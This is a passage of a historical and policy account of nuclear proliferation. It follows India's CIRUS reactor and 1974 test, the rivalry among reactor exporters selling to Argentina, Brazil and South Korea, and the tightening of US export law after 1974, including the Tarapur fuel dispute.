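At the opening in January 1965, Bhabha said the plant had been "designed and built entirely by our own scientists and engineers". This was largely true of the construction but not of the design. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) cites the plant as evidence against the popular Indian belief that the programme was always self-reliant. The claim still had practical value. Because India had bought drawings rather than a finished plant, no supplier had required it to make promises about the plant or had any right to inspect it.

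Vitro's drawings would have been of little use without people who could adapt them, and foreign training helped provide those people. Over 1,100 Indian scientists trained at American facilities between 1955 and 1974, according to Foreign Policy In Focus. GAO's count, which runs to 1977, is somewhat higher. Canada also trained many Indian physicists and engineers at Chalk River. India was not among the 26 countries that received American reactor grants, but GAO lists about $1.6 million in American aid for Indian nuclear research and engineering.

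### How much plutonium CIRUS made

A reactor that runs on natural uranium makes roughly 0.9 grams of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat. At 40 megawatts, CIRUS would have made about 13 kg a year if it had never stopped:

40 megawatts × 365 days × 0.9 grams ≈ 13 kg

Published estimates are lower and differ mainly in how much of the time they assume the reactor ran. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn gives 6.6 kg of plutonium a year, equivalent to running at full power half the time. The Indian news site Firstpost reports a 1968 Canadian figure of up to 12 kg, which would mean the reactor ran almost constantly. The IAEA's planning quantity for one bomb is 8 kg, so at these rates CIRUS made enough for a bomb every 8 to 15 months.

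In January 1972 State Department analysts thought that India could produce 20 to 30 weapons. By the estimates used here, CIRUS had made enough plutonium for 9 to 17 weapons, at the IAEA's figure of 8 kg each. The analysts must have assumed that a weapon would need less plutonium than that, or that the reactor had worked better than it had.

Indian operators also ran the reactor in a way that suited weapons production. Plutonium from fully used fuel is less suitable for bombs, so a government that wants weapons removes the fuel early. In May 1964, State Department intelligence analysts reported that India was changing the CIRUS fuel every six months. According to Sarkar, research and training might have explained this, but the analysts were suspicious. They concluded, in the report as quoted by The Hindu, that India could begin developing nuclear weapons if it chose, though there was no evidence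 that it had started.

That year India also replaced the Canadian uranium in CIRUS with its own. Bhabha held that Canadian controls no longer covered the fuel and that the United States had sold the heavy water outright.

### From the war with China to a "peaceful" project

In October 1962 China attacked along the disputed Himalayan border and defeated the Indian army within a month. Nehru put Bhabha on a new National Defence Council. Parliament raised the nuclear budget by 76%, to about $48 million, but Nehru still refused to build a bomb.

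American officials expected a Chinese nuclear test and feared that India would respond with its own. In 1961 the State Department's chief planner suggested helping India to explode a device before China did, but Secretary of State Dean Rusk rejected the idea. In 1963 the United States instead agreed to build the power station at Tarapur. George Perkovich, in *India's Nuclear Bomb* (1999), thinks that the wish to promote nuclear power overrode any worry about weapons. Sarkar instead reads the documents as showing that Kennedy's officials sold the reactors partly to prevent an Indian bomb, by giving India a prestigious civilian project that would depend on American fuel. Her reading explains why Washington was so concerned that France might win the contract.

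China exploded its first bomb on 16 October 1964. Lal Bahadur Shastri, who had succeeded Nehru that June, opposed an Indian bomb on moral grounds and because of the cost. Bhabha undermined the cost argument by claiming that a two-megaton explosion would cost only $600,000. This was the price the Americans had published for their Plowshare explosives, and it left out everything India would have to spend before it could make one. In January 1965 Bhabha told Jerome Wiesner, a former American presidential science adviser, that a crude device would cost about $10 million. In 1966 a British government panel put the extra cost of a single test at about £1 million, or $2.8 million, because India had already built almost everything else it needed.

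On 27 November 1964 Shastri defeated a motion in parliament calling for nuclear weapons, but he conceded that India should develop nuclear devices as far as possible for peaceful purposes. Work on underground explosions probably began around then. The CIA called this a political compromise, since opponents of the bomb could say that policy had not changed, while its supporters would not lose a year. American officials soon called the danger the "Plowshare loophole".

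Other Indian officials were more concerned with China's bomb than with civil uses such as digging canals. A foreign ministry paper written two days before the debate argued that India's only option was "some kind of a counterblast to the Chinese bomb". In 1965 India fought Pakistan, and China threatened to intervene on Pakistan's side. India then sought guarantees against a Chinese nuclear attack and, according to the National Security Archive, argued that these might make its own bomb unnecessary. It found none satisfactory. Shastri and Bhabha both died in January 1966, and India later refused to sign the NPT.

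### Warnings from Canada and the United States

According to Firstpost, Canadian inspectors who visited CIRUS in June 1968 were alarmed to find that India had irradiated fuel in the way that produces weapons-grade plutonium. The National Security Archive notes that India insisted on its freedom to use nuclear technology "for any peaceful purposes", including explosives. The Americans replied that this amounted to developing weapons.

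In October 1970 the State Department formally warned India that nobody could distinguish a peaceful explosion from a weapons test, and that a test would be incompatible with the two countries' nuclear agreements. In an accompanying note, it added that the United States would not regard explosives made with plutonium from CIRUS as a peaceful use, whatever their purpose. India had stopped releasing statistics on plutonium production, and the Canadian prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, directly warned the Indians not to use Canadian plutonium in any nuclear device. In a letter of October 1971 he added that if India did so, Canada would reassess their nuclear cooperation.

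The United States had not decided how to respond to an Indian test. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) records that in March 1972 a State Department official thought any punishment would depend on whether India had broken existing agreements. Nixon and Kissinger cared little about nuclear proliferation. In September 1972 American officials completed a study that recommended trying to prevent or delay a test. They sent it to Kissinger, who did not act on it, though by then it was probably too late.

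### The decision and the explosion

Perkovich, whom the Archive quotes, tentatively dates firm support for a nuclear device to late 1971, the start of work on the main components to spring 1972, and Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's approval of the final preparations to that September. In December 1971 India had defeated Pakistan in the war that created Bangladesh. The United States had sided with Pakistan. Pakistan's new leader, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, decided early in 1972 to seek a bomb, and the political scientist Jacques Hymans suggests that Gandhi knew of this before she made her choice.

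American intelligence received several hints. In June 1972 a Japanese diplomat, Ryohei Murata, told the State Department that India had decided to test and would use the desert in Rajasthan. He was right about the place and nearly right about the decision, but his foreign ministry had not endorsed the report and the Americans discounted it. In August 1972 American analysts thought the chance that India had decided to test was about even. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission's representative in India, John Pinajian, suspected a test because officials at Trombay kept him away from people and laboratories. In January 1974 the American embassy thought an early test was less likely than before.

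The device exploded underground at Pokhran, in Rajasthan. Indian officials put its yield at about 12 kilotons, but most foreign estimates are lower. The French atomic energy commission sent congratulations, according to the Wilson Center's *From the Peaceful Atom to the Peaceful Explosion*, while the French foreign ministry began to renegotiate France's nuclear contracts with India. India did not build an arsenal immediately after the test. The National Security Archive dates India's basic decision to produce weapons to the 1980s, and the country did not test again until 1998.

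Regular inspections might not have stopped the test. Canada's nuclear regulators concluded in 1972 that India could easily divert enough material for a first device and pass it off as scrap or processing losses. But India would then have had to cheat, whereas under the 1956 contracts it only had to interpret "peaceful" use as including a nuclear explosion.

### Whether the test broke a promise

The Wisconsin Project points out that India had to call the device peaceful because it had promised to use both the reactor and the heavy water peacefully. India's legal case was stronger than this suggests, because neither promise defined "peaceful" or mentioned explosions. The United States began a peaceful nuclear explosions programme in 1957, the year after it promised the heavy water, and the Soviet Union followed. The NPT banned all nuclear explosives for its non-nuclear members, but India had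 not joined. India had also said openly since at least 1968 that it read its promises as allowing peaceful explosions, and neither supplier had withdrawn.

The United States and Canada replied that a civilian nuclear explosive cannot be distinguished from a weapon. If that is right, no nuclear explosive can count as peaceful, and the 1956 wording excluded explosives even though nobody had said so. India also knew from the warnings of the early 1970s how its suppliers understood the promise.

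This reply has two weaknesses. First, a party to a contract can't normally change its terms by announcing fourteen years later how it interprets them. The warnings prove that India was not misled, but they don't prove that it had agreed to the American interpretation. Second, the United States was still setting off nuclear explosions under Colorado in 1973 to release natural gas, and calling them peaceful. It could answer that it already had weapons and learned little of military value from such tests, but the heavy-water contract made no such distinction.

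Schneider was more cautious in his cable than later American critics of India. He wrote that the United States would "have a problem" with the Indian government if the plutonium had come from CIRUS, and added that the Indians did not accept the American interpretation. He had also checked Indian officials' public statements. In May 1973, for example, Gandhi had mentioned studies of the "ecological and geological aspects of nuclear explosives". Schneider concluded, "We find no dissimulation here."

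India's reading of the contracts was therefore defensible, but its claim that the test had a peaceful purpose is much harder to believe. India never used a nuclear explosive for mining or digging, and in 1997 Raja Ramanna, who had directed the work at Trombay, said publicly that the 1974 device had been a bomb. If the 1956 contracts had forbidden any nuclear explosion, as the NPT later did, they would have prevented the dispute, but India might still have carried out the test.

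### Whether India would have tested without help

| What the test needed | Foreign contribution | Indian contribution | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor | Canadian design, equipment, supervision and over half the cost | Site, labour, materials and the remaining cost | Peaceful use |
| Heavy water | American sale | None at the start | Peaceful use |
| Uranium | Canadian fuel at first | All the fuel from about 1964 | Canadian controls on Canadian fuel |
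| Reprocessing plant | American designs | Adaptation and construction | None |
| Explosive device | No known help | Design and construction | None |

India could have replaced the heavy water most easily. Its first heavy-water plant, at Nangal in Punjab, opened in 1962 and could make about 14 tonnes a year, so refusing the American sale might have delayed CIRUS by three or four years. Without Vitro's drawings, Indian engineers could still have worked from published chemistry, but more slowly and with more mistakes.

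The reactor was harder to replace. In 1954 Bhabha asked Britain for advice on a 5-megawatt heavy-water reactor that India would build itself. A reactor of that size would have taken about five years to make 8 kg of plutonium, even if it ran without a break. India's first large research reactor of its own design, the 100-megawatt Dhruva, did not start until 1985, and its builders had by then run CIRUS for 25 years. If every supplier had refused, India would probably not have had enough plutonium for a test before the late 1970s. If only Canada had refused, the delay would have been shorter, because Bhabha could have turned to France, which offered him power reactors without safeguards in the early 1960s.

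A delay in getting plutonium would not necessarily have delayed the test by the same amount. India could separate plutonium from 1964 but did not test until 1974, so for much of that time the timing depended on its leaders' decisions rather than on its reactors. How much foreign help mattered therefore depends on why those leaders decided to test.

Perkovich argues that the scientists of the 1960s acted without any national security strategy. The National Interest's *The Recent Declassification of India's Secret 'Long Telegram'* disputes this. It cites a note by Gandhi's secretary, P. N. Haksar, probably from 1968, and other papers in which Indian strategists worried about China's repeated tests. Sarkar also treats China and territorial insecurity as central. If fear of China drove the decision, India would have looked for another route to plutonium after 1964, and foreign help mainly made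 the test happen sooner. If Perkovich is right, foreign help also built up the laboratories whose leaders wanted a test and could tell each prime minister that one would be cheap.

The Indian papers show that the fear was real, but they don't explain why India waited ten years after the Chinese test, exploded one device and then put off building weapons. Perkovich's account fits that pattern better. Without CIRUS and the Trombay plant, Gandhi would probably have had nothing to approve in 1972, and India's first test would more likely have come in the 1980s.

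## Competition among suppliers and weaker export conditions, 1960–1976

India got CIRUS without regular inspections partly because Homi Bhabha had other possible suppliers. Few buyers had that choice in 1956. By the late 1960s, however, American, Canadian, British, French and West German companies were all trying to sell nuclear power stations abroad, so a country that disliked one seller's conditions could ask another.

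### Safeguards as part of the price

A reactor contract has to settle which sites inspectors may enter, whether its terms also cover copies of the reactor, who decides what happens to the plutonium in the used fuel, and whether "peaceful use" includes explosions. A buyer may be willing to pay more to avoid restrictions on these points, either because it wants the option of building weapons or because it resents the restrictions. If the seller lowers its price, it loses profit, but if it drops a restriction, other countries bear most of the added risk of another nuclear-armed state.

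Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, builds a theory on this kind of bargaining. She argues that sellers care most about market share, so a buyer can start a bidding war by telling each seller about the others. Even a company negotiating alone with a customer knows that the customer could go elsewhere. She also gives a formula for the number of ways a buyer can set *r* out of *n* suppliers against each other, *n*!/(*r*!(*n* − *r*)!), so ten suppliers taken four at a time give 210 combinations. Gheorghe calls these possible bids, but that overstates the buyer's advantage because there are still only ten sellers. Going from one seller to two probably matters more than any later increase.

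Homi Bhabha, who led India's nuclear program, was good at using competition among suppliers to India's advantage. In July 1955, while the United States was arranging to supply a research reactor near Bombay, he accepted an invitation to Moscow, and Indian officials would neither confirm nor deny that they had reached an agreement there. Romania later negotiated with at least seven Western countries. In the late 1960s, according to Gheorghe, Canada's state nuclear company, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), made such a generous offer that its director general asked, "Are we that desperate?!"

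### Argentina's two reactors

The table gives the terms of five sales from the period.

| Sale | Conditions in the final deal | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| West Germany to Argentina, 1968: Atucha power reactor | IAEA inspection of that station only | Started up in 1974 |
| Canada to Argentina, 1973: Embalse power reactor | IAEA inspection, plus a ban on any nuclear explosive, added by 1976 | Started up in 1983 |
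| West Germany to Brazil, 1975: up to eight power reactors, with enrichment and reprocessing technology | IAEA inspection of the plants and of copies, and a ban on any nuclear explosive | One reactor running by 2000, no working enrichment or reprocessing plant |
| Canada to South Korea, 1973–76: power reactor | NPT membership and Canadian controls on the plutonium | In service from 1983 |
| France to South Korea, 1975: reprocessing plant | IAEA inspection | Cancelled in January 1976 |

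Argentina wanted to fuel its reactor with its own natural uranium, which ruled out the light-water designs that American companies offered. Siemens won the Atucha contract with a heavy-water design and generous West German loans. The station would generate about 320 megawatts of electricity and produce roughly 100 kg or more of plutonium a year, at least a dozen times the IAEA's significant quantity. West Germany did not ask Argentina to join the newly negotiated NPT or to open its other nuclear sites to inspection.

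In 1973 Argentina chose a Canadian heavy-water reactor for its second nuclear power station. India conducted its nuclear test a few months after the contract was signed, and Canada then reopened the terms. Argentina agreed not to use the reactor or its plutonium for any explosive, peaceful or otherwise. It still refused to join the NPT, but Canada went ahead with the sale.

Nobody has shown that Argentina took plutonium from either station for weapons. But the inspections left it free to build other plants without telling anyone, and in 1983 it announced that it had secretly developed uranium enrichment.

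### The American lead and the fuel suspension of 1974

American light-water reactors outsold their foreign competitors by two to one in the Atoms for Peace years, according to the NRC's *The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's International Assistance Program*. Subsidised enriched fuel was a large part of their appeal. Officials also thought the lead helped non-proliferation because it tied customers to American and IAEA safeguards.

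The American lead was shrinking by the early 1970s, when, according to the NRC history, allies had become competitors. Siemens and the French company Framatome had learned the business from Westinghouse, building their first light-water reactors under its licence. Between 1974 and 1976, West German and French companies won the big orders from Brazil, Iran and South Africa, though American companies still sold reactors to Spain, Taiwan and South Korea. GAO reported that in June 1974 the Commerce Department put American exports of nuclear plants and equipment at about $1 billion a year, and that fuel and enrichment services brought in roughly $400 million more.

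In July 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission stopped signing new enrichment contracts because existing customers had booked all the capacity of its three plants. It also made its commitments to dozens of foreign reactors, including two planned in Brazil, conditional on American power stations starting to use recycled plutonium, which would free some enriched uranium for others.

A light-water reactor needs enriched fuel for thirty years or more, and the Commission was the only established supplier for most of the non-communist world. From the way the Commission allocated its remaining supply, a foreign utility could reasonably conclude that its fuel would depend on Washington's diplomacy. That same month, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee asked GAO to examine why Egypt and Israel had been offered provisional fuel contracts when the Commission was turning down American customers.

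European governments had already begun to build their own enrichment plants. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had set up Urenco in 1971, and a French-led group had founded Eurodif in 1973. The suspension made it much easier for these companies to find customers. It also gave countries outside Europe a respectable civilian reason to want their own enrichment plants.

### Brazil's package

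Brazil had bought its first power reactor from Westinghouse and depended on American fuel for it. In June 1975, less than a year after the suspension, it signed an agreement with West Germany for up to eight large reactors and help with uranium mining, enrichment, fuel fabrication and reprocessing. No supplier had openly offered such a complete nuclear industry to a country outside the NPT before.

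American officials urged the West German government to leave out the enrichment and reprocessing plants, the most dangerous items in the package, but it refused. The plants helped to win the order, and the bargaining thus affected which technology was sold. They were a large part of what made the German offer better than an American one, since the US government did not allow Westinghouse to sell them.

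The safeguards in West Germany's agreement with Brazil were stricter than usual and also covered any plant Brazil might build for itself with the German technology. The enrichment method West Germany supplied, which forced uranium gas through curved nozzles at high speed, used a great deal of electricity and never worked commercially. Brazil did not build the reprocessing plant. From the late 1970s its armed forces instead ran a secret programme with centrifuges developed in Brazil, which no inspector visited. The German agreement provided trained people for that programme, but its strict terms were probably one reason Brazil kept the programme separate.

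### Canada's reactor for South Korea

Five countries offered to build South Korea's first power reactor. Gheorghe thinks the British bid was more attractive than the American one because it would have reduced South Korea's dependence on American enriched uranium. The United States won by applying political pressure and offering loans from the Export-Import Bank.

President Park Chung-hee became interested in nuclear weapons after 1969, when President Nixon told Asian allies to do more for their own defence. Park needed plutonium, but South Korea's agreement with Washington barred the country from reprocessing American fuel without US consent. The government therefore looked to Canada for heavy-water reactors and to France for a reprocessing plant.

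Jang (2017), in *Bringing Seoul into the Nonproliferation Regime*, uses Korean and Canadian archives to trace Canada's reactor negotiations with South Korea. AECL's president visited Seoul in April 1973. Shaul Eisenberg, the broker who arranged the trip, later received an $18 million commission, which he shared with Korean politicians. Canada wanted to sell a CANDU, a large power reactor, together with an NRX research reactor, the type that made India's plutonium. Operators can refuel a CANDU while it is running, which makes its plutonium harder to account for. That August, the Canadian ambassador asked about ratification of the NPT, which South Korea had signed in 1968, and a minister told him that the National Assembly had been too busy. This was a poor excuse, since Park controlled the Assembly, but the ambassador did not press the point.

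By early May 1974, Canada and South Korea had almost finished their agreement. On 23 May, five days after the Indian nuclear test, the Canadian embassy still wanted to sign as soon as possible. On 10 June it proposed new terms that extended Canadian controls to all plutonium made in the reactors, including later generations of material. The ambassador hinted that a loan of about C$570 million depended on South Korea's answer. South Korea's atomic research institute called the demand unprecedented, but the cabinet accepted it in July.

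In November 1974 a policy paper for the Canadian cabinet suggested considering an end to the negotiations with South Korea, because the reactor might help a weapons programme. On 12 December ministers discussed the risk of losing the sale to the United States if they pressed too hard, and left the terms unchanged. A week later they made ratification of the NPT a further condition of the sale. South Korean ministers recommended acceptance in January 1975, Park approved it on 7 March, and the National Assembly ratified the treaty on 19 March.

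Canada was taking less of a risk than the December discussion suggests. The South Korean foreign minister had already told his Canadian counterpart that he might ask his government to ratify the treaty if the sale depended on it. South Korea also wanted heavy-water reactors, and its officials believed Canada was the only producer. The ministers tried to create some competition by recommending that South Korea postpone the purchase and invite bids for other reactor types if Canada would not sell both reactors. But this would have made South Korea more dependent on American fuel, which it was trying to avoid. Argentina had already bought a heavy-water reactor from West Germany and could more easily refuse the treaty. South Korea had fewer alternatives and accepted stricter terms, as the bargaining theory predicts.

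Historians disagree about who deserves the credit for South Korea's ratification. The Korea Economic Institute of America (2026) follows the usual account, in which Washington used its technical cooperation as leverage. Jang finds little evidence of this before the decision. In January 1975 the State Department confirmed that it had not made any American dealings with South Korea conditional on ratification, and American agencies agreed only in late February that South Korea had a weapons programme. These dates are hard to reconcile with the usual account. American pressure mattered much more after ratification, which did not end the weapons programme. The government suspended it only in December 1976.

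### The French reprocessing plant

On 12 April 1975, less than a month after its vote to ratify the NPT, South Korea signed a contract for a reprocessing plant with the French company Saint-Gobain Techniques Nouvelles. The project was lawful because the NPT did not forbid reprocessing, and in September the IAEA's board approved safeguards for the plant. Israel had accepted no comparable safeguards when it bought the Dimona plant from France.

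American officials did not think inspection was enough. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger worried that exporters "in their competitive zeal to make a sale" would not insist on proper safeguards. Washington first suggested a reprocessing centre shared by several countries. South Korean officials welcomed the idea, partly because it would give them a second offer to set against the French one, and the Americans turned their attention to the suppliers. Washington also threatened to withhold loans for American reactors and to end all nuclear trade. In March 1975 the Export-Import Bank had a loan of about $79 million pending for a South Korean nuclear power project.

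*The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers* (Choi and Lee, 2024) describes a French government divided over the sale. The French atomic energy commission and the prime minister, Jacques Chirac, wanted to export the plant. President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing wanted American help with ballistic missiles and an advanced computer, and was willing to give up the sale, but he did not want to be seen cancelling a contract on American orders. He delayed approval and asked President Gerald Ford to get South Korea to withdraw. Gheorghe adds that France wanted compensation. Canada meanwhile withheld its signature from the reactor agreement. South Korea gave up the plant in January 1976, and Canada went ahead with the CANDU but never sold South Korea the NRX.

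The suppliers had prevented South Korea from playing them off against each other, but France had in effect moved its bargaining from Seoul to Washington, where it could ask for something more valuable than a reprocessing contract. France's similar contract with Pakistan lasted longer.

### Rivalry between great powers, or lessons from India?

Gheorghe argues that relations between the great powers determine how much freedom buyers have. In her account, great powers want to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and the best way is a cartel of suppliers that all refuse to sell enrichment and reprocessing plants and demand the same inspections, but rivals find it hard to run one. Her theory therefore predicts rapid proliferation during the intense Cold War of 1945–1974, slower proliferation in the calmer years to 1990, and none under American dominance. The totals fit this prediction, with seven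 countries acquiring nuclear weapons in the first period, two in the second, and no net change in the third, when North Korea acquired them and South Africa gave them up.

The totals are weaker evidence than they look. The first four of the seven countries built their bombs mainly through their own military programmes, and China and Israel got their most important help from a friendly government for strategic reasons, as Kroenig's theory in *Exporting the Bomb* (2009) would predict. Only India clearly fits the pattern of a buyer choosing among competing suppliers.

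The sales of 1974–1976 only partly fit the pattern of competition weakening export conditions. Canada tightened its terms in June 1974, before the main suppliers began meeting in 1975 to agree on common guidelines, and West Germany signed with Brazil after the meetings had started. Woodslane's *Market of Doom*, a bookseller's description of Gheorghe's later book, lists Brazil among the latecomers who met "a coordinated wall of supplier discipline", which is hard to reconcile with the package Brazil got in 1975. Romania also obtained easier terms in 1978, when a French company sold it shielded chambers for handling used fuel at a better price and with less intrusive inspections than the American offer. Romanian scientists later used the chambers to extract plutonium.

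Early (2020), in *Article Review 136*, suggests two simpler explanations for the decline in proliferation: treaties and export rules grew stronger, and suppliers learned from India what was unsafe to sell. Learning explains Canada's behaviour well, but a supplier that sets stricter terms than its rivals can lose customers. In 1979 Canada offered Argentina a third reactor and a heavy-water plant, on condition that it accept full-scope safeguards. Argentina bought them from West Germany and Switzerland instead, for several hundred million dollars more, and had to accept inspection only of what it bought. Argentina also had other reasons, including wanting to repeat the Atucha design, so avoiding inspections does not account for all of the extra cost.

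Early thinks the next decade or two could settle the argument. The world is again dividing among several rival powers, and Gheorghe expects sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants to rise sharply as a result. If suppliers learned a lasting lesson in 1974, they should limit these sales even when their governments are rivals.

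## The American retreat after 1974 and later reversals

The American government at first said as little as possible about India's nuclear test. On 19 May 1974, the day after the explosion, Kissinger (1974) cabled Washington that it would be "highly unwise" to organise a worldwide reaction. He argued that the test must have come from a long-term programme, so condemning it would only antagonise India, and that American "breastbeating" would hardly affect what other countries did. Officials could say that the United States opposed the spread of nuclear weapons, but only if asked. Kissinger also ordered a review of non-proliferation policy.

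In June Kissinger had lunch with the Indian ambassador, T. N. Kaul. According to Kaul's report, quoted in Frontline's *Kissinger and India's Bomb*, Kissinger said he had stopped the State Department from campaigning against India and did not mind if India made nuclear weapons. Kissinger may have been flattering Kaul, but the May cable confirms that he had prevented a campaign.

Canada, whose reactor had made the plutonium, suspended nuclear cooperation with India within days of the 1974 test and ended it in 1976. India had to finish a half-built Canadian power reactor in Rajasthan on its own, which took until about 1981. The National Security Archive notes that the Soviet Union, which had tried to dissuade India from testing, did not criticise it afterwards and replaced some of the Canadian supplies. Canada's punishment therefore slowed India's civilian programme without forcing India to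 accept new conditions.

### Wohlstetter's argument

Albert Wohlstetter, a nuclear strategist at the University of Chicago, thought even strict inspection would leave a large gap. He explained why in a 1976 study for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and in "Spreading the Bomb Without Quite Breaking the Rules", an article in *Foreign Policy* that winter. The NPT allows members without nuclear weapons to own a reprocessing plant and a stock of separated plutonium if inspectors can check both. A government could secretly prepare the other parts of a weapon while its plutonium stayed under inspection, and break the rule on nuclear material only at the end.

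Inspectors cannot stop a government from taking its own plutonium. They can only warn other governments, which then need time to act. The IAEA later estimated that a prepared state that had already separated its plutonium could make weapon components in one to three weeks instead of months, or in seven to ten days if the plutonium was in metal form. Wohlstetter concluded that suppliers should stop spreading reprocessing plants, with or without inspection. He also argued that countries would lose little without them, because recycling plutonium in ordinary reactors saved hardly any money.

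Wohlstetter's argument was about how much warning other governments would get if a country able to make a bomb quickly decided to build one. The usual reply is that such a country may never want a bomb. Japan has separated plutonium for decades and keeps more than 8 tonnes at home, about a thousand times the IAEA's "significant quantity", yet it has not built a weapon. But Japan's restraint so far doesn't lengthen the warning other governments would get if it changed its mind.

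### From Ford's statement to the 1978 Act

The main suppliers began meeting privately in London in 1975. By 1977 fifteen countries had agreed on guidelines that required buyers to accept inspection of nuclear exports and promise not to use them in any explosive. The guidelines also called for "restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants. France and West Germany would not make full-scope safeguards a condition of sale. The participants later became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

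President Ford went further on 28 October 1976, five days before he lost the election to Jimmy Carter. He said that "avoidance of proliferation must take precedence over economic interests" and that reprocessing should not go ahead unless the world could control the risks. He asked all suppliers to stop exporting enrichment and reprocessing technology for at least three years. American officials had told other countries for two decades that they would eventually need separated plutonium, and were now advising them to wait.

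In April 1977 Carter indefinitely postponed commercial reprocessing in the United States and delayed the breeder programme. He refused federal support for a nearly finished reprocessing plant at Barnwell, South Carolina, and kept the ban on exporting enrichment and reprocessing technology. He hoped other countries would follow the example, but said he would not impose it on allies that already had reprocessing plants.

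Carter also proposed the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, in which experts from more than 40 countries worked from October 1977 to February 1980. American officials wanted it to show that countries could manage without separated plutonium. The experts found no fuel cycle that was economical and could not be put to military use, and they accepted that countries with little uranium might reasonably want breeder reactors. They did agree that recycling plutonium in ordinary reactors offered little economic benefit. The evaluation gave American officials time to talk to their allies, but the allies kept their existing plans.

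Congress meanwhile turned the new policy into law through the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which it passed almost unanimously and Carter signed on 10 March 1978. The Congressional Research Service's 2014 report *Nuclear Energy Cooperation with Foreign Countries* calls it perhaps the most significant congressional action to regulate nuclear trade. Existing customers without nuclear weapons had two years to accept full-scope safeguards or lose American exports. Officials considering a request to reprocess American fuel had to apply Wohlstetter's test, giving most weight to whether the United States would get "timely warning" of any diversion.

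The Arms Control Association (2026), a Washington group that favours strict controls, lists the nine conditions that an agreement for cooperation must now meet. The table compares some of the current rules with those of 1955.

| | Standard research-reactor agreement, 1955 | Agreement under the present law |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities under safeguards | Only those using American exports | All facilities in a country without nuclear weapons |
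| Duration | Five years, after which the fuel went back | As long as the exports exist |
| Reprocessing | Ruled out, because the United States took back the used fuel | Only with American consent |
| Congressional review | 30 days | 90 days |

The United States may also demand its exports back if a country without nuclear weapons explodes a nuclear device. A president can exempt an agreement from any of the nine conditions, but Congress must then vote to approve it.

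### The fuel for Tarapur

The new law soon conflicted with a 1963 agreement in which the United States had promised to supply all the enriched uranium for India's power station at Tarapur for thirty years. India had promised to use no other fuel there and to accept inspection of the station. It had not agreed to inspection of its other facilities, and after 1978 it refused to.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over export licensing in 1975, was independent of the President. According to the NRC history, it was unclear at first whether the commission could block an export that the President supported. In April 1978 the commissioners split evenly over a fuel shipment to Tarapur in India, and Carter authorised it himself. In May 1980 they unanimously rejected two more applications, for a total of 38 tons of fuel. Carter overruled them, partly because he wanted good relations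 with India after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The House voted 298 to 98 to stop him, but the Senate supported him by 48 to 46.

India argued that if the United States broke its promise to supply fuel, India would no longer have to keep its promises about inspection and used fuel. If the United States enforced its new law, the Tarapur reactors might therefore lose the safeguards they already had. Based on the earlier figures for light-water reactors, Tarapur's two 190-megawatt units could make 80 to 90 kg of plutonium a year at full output, enough for about ten bombs by the IAEA's measure.

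In 1982 President Reagan and Indira Gandhi agreed that France would supply the fuel instead, and Tarapur stayed under inspection. After the agreement expired in 1993, India kept the station under safeguards and bought fuel from China and later Russia. The dispute brought no additional Indian facility under inspection. It also gave other customers reason to doubt long-term American fuel contracts, a few years after the Atomic Energy Commission had suspended new ones.

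Canada had more success when it changed its terms, because it picked customers that needed its uranium and had little reason to refuse. In January 1977 it stopped shipments to Japan and the European Community until they accepted stricter controls, and resumed them about a year later. India, by contrast, had another possible supplier and valued its freedom from inspection more than reliable fuel.

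### The objections of allies and developing countries

Japan had just finished a reprocessing plant at Tokai when Carter announced his policy. It imported almost all its energy and had planned for years to use plutonium in breeders. But much of its used fuel came from American uranium, so Japan needed American permission to reprocess it. Japanese officials complained that the United States, with its own uranium and coal, could give up plutonium more easily than Japan could. In September 1977 the United States let the plant process up to 99 tonnes of fuel over two years. A later agreement gave Japan consent in advance.

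The West German government refused to cancel its 1975 contract with Brazil, arguing that a supplier must keep its agreements and that the IAEA would inspect the plants. In June 1977 it promised to sell no more reprocessing plants, a promise France had made the previous December. Euratom, which handled nuclear agreements for the European Community, refused for years to give the United States the new rights over reprocessing that the 1978 Act required. To let trade continue, American presidents signed annual waivers from 1980 until a new agreement in 1995.

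Developing countries objected that the suppliers were restricting technology the NPT had promised its members. They had not taken part in the London talks, and they saw that industrial countries would keep their own enrichment and reprocessing plants. Wohlstetter answered that the treaty's right to peaceful technology couldn't cover activities that brought a country within days of a bomb. That is a reasonable reading of the treaty's purpose, but it applies equally to Japan and West Germany, which got much gentler treatment than Brazil or South Korea.

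The American economic argument against reprocessing and breeder reactors has held up better than its critics expected. Reagan lifted the ban on commercial reprocessing in 1981, but no American company resumed reprocessing, and breeders did not become competitive in Japan or Europe either.

### What the retreat achieved and what it cost

The strongest evidence for the retreat is that trade in enrichment and reprocessing technology stopped. In 2014 the Congressional Research Service found that no state with this technology planned to transfer it. India, Iran, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan had obtained it secretly or before suppliers began to coordinate their exports. The Service also found that no country with full-scope safeguards and a good record with the IAEA had used declared facilities to make weapon material. That finding does not cover secret plants or governments that broke their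 safeguards agreements.

The full-scope condition had some effect on individual countries. Egypt ratified the NPT in February 1981 and signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States that June. Taiwan, which depended on the United States for both security and nuclear fuel, had already given up its reprocessing work under American pressure in 1976 and 1977. But the other suppliers did not make full-scope safeguards a general condition of new sales until 1992, so for fourteen years a country that rejected the American terms could still try another seller.

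American companies lost ground. According to the Congressional Research Service, General Electric and Westinghouse supplied about three dozen reactors to foreign utilities from the 1960s to the 1980s, but only about ten in the two decades before 2014. By then the United States had 7% of the world's enrichment capacity.

The 1978 Act probably caused only a small part of this decline. European competitors were already taking fuel and reactor orders before it passed, and American manufacturers were losing business at home. Uncertainty over export licences made these manufacturers less attractive to foreign buyers, but they would have faced strong competition anyway. As fewer customers depended on American fuel and equipment, Washington had less power to make buyers accept its conditions.

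### The exception for India

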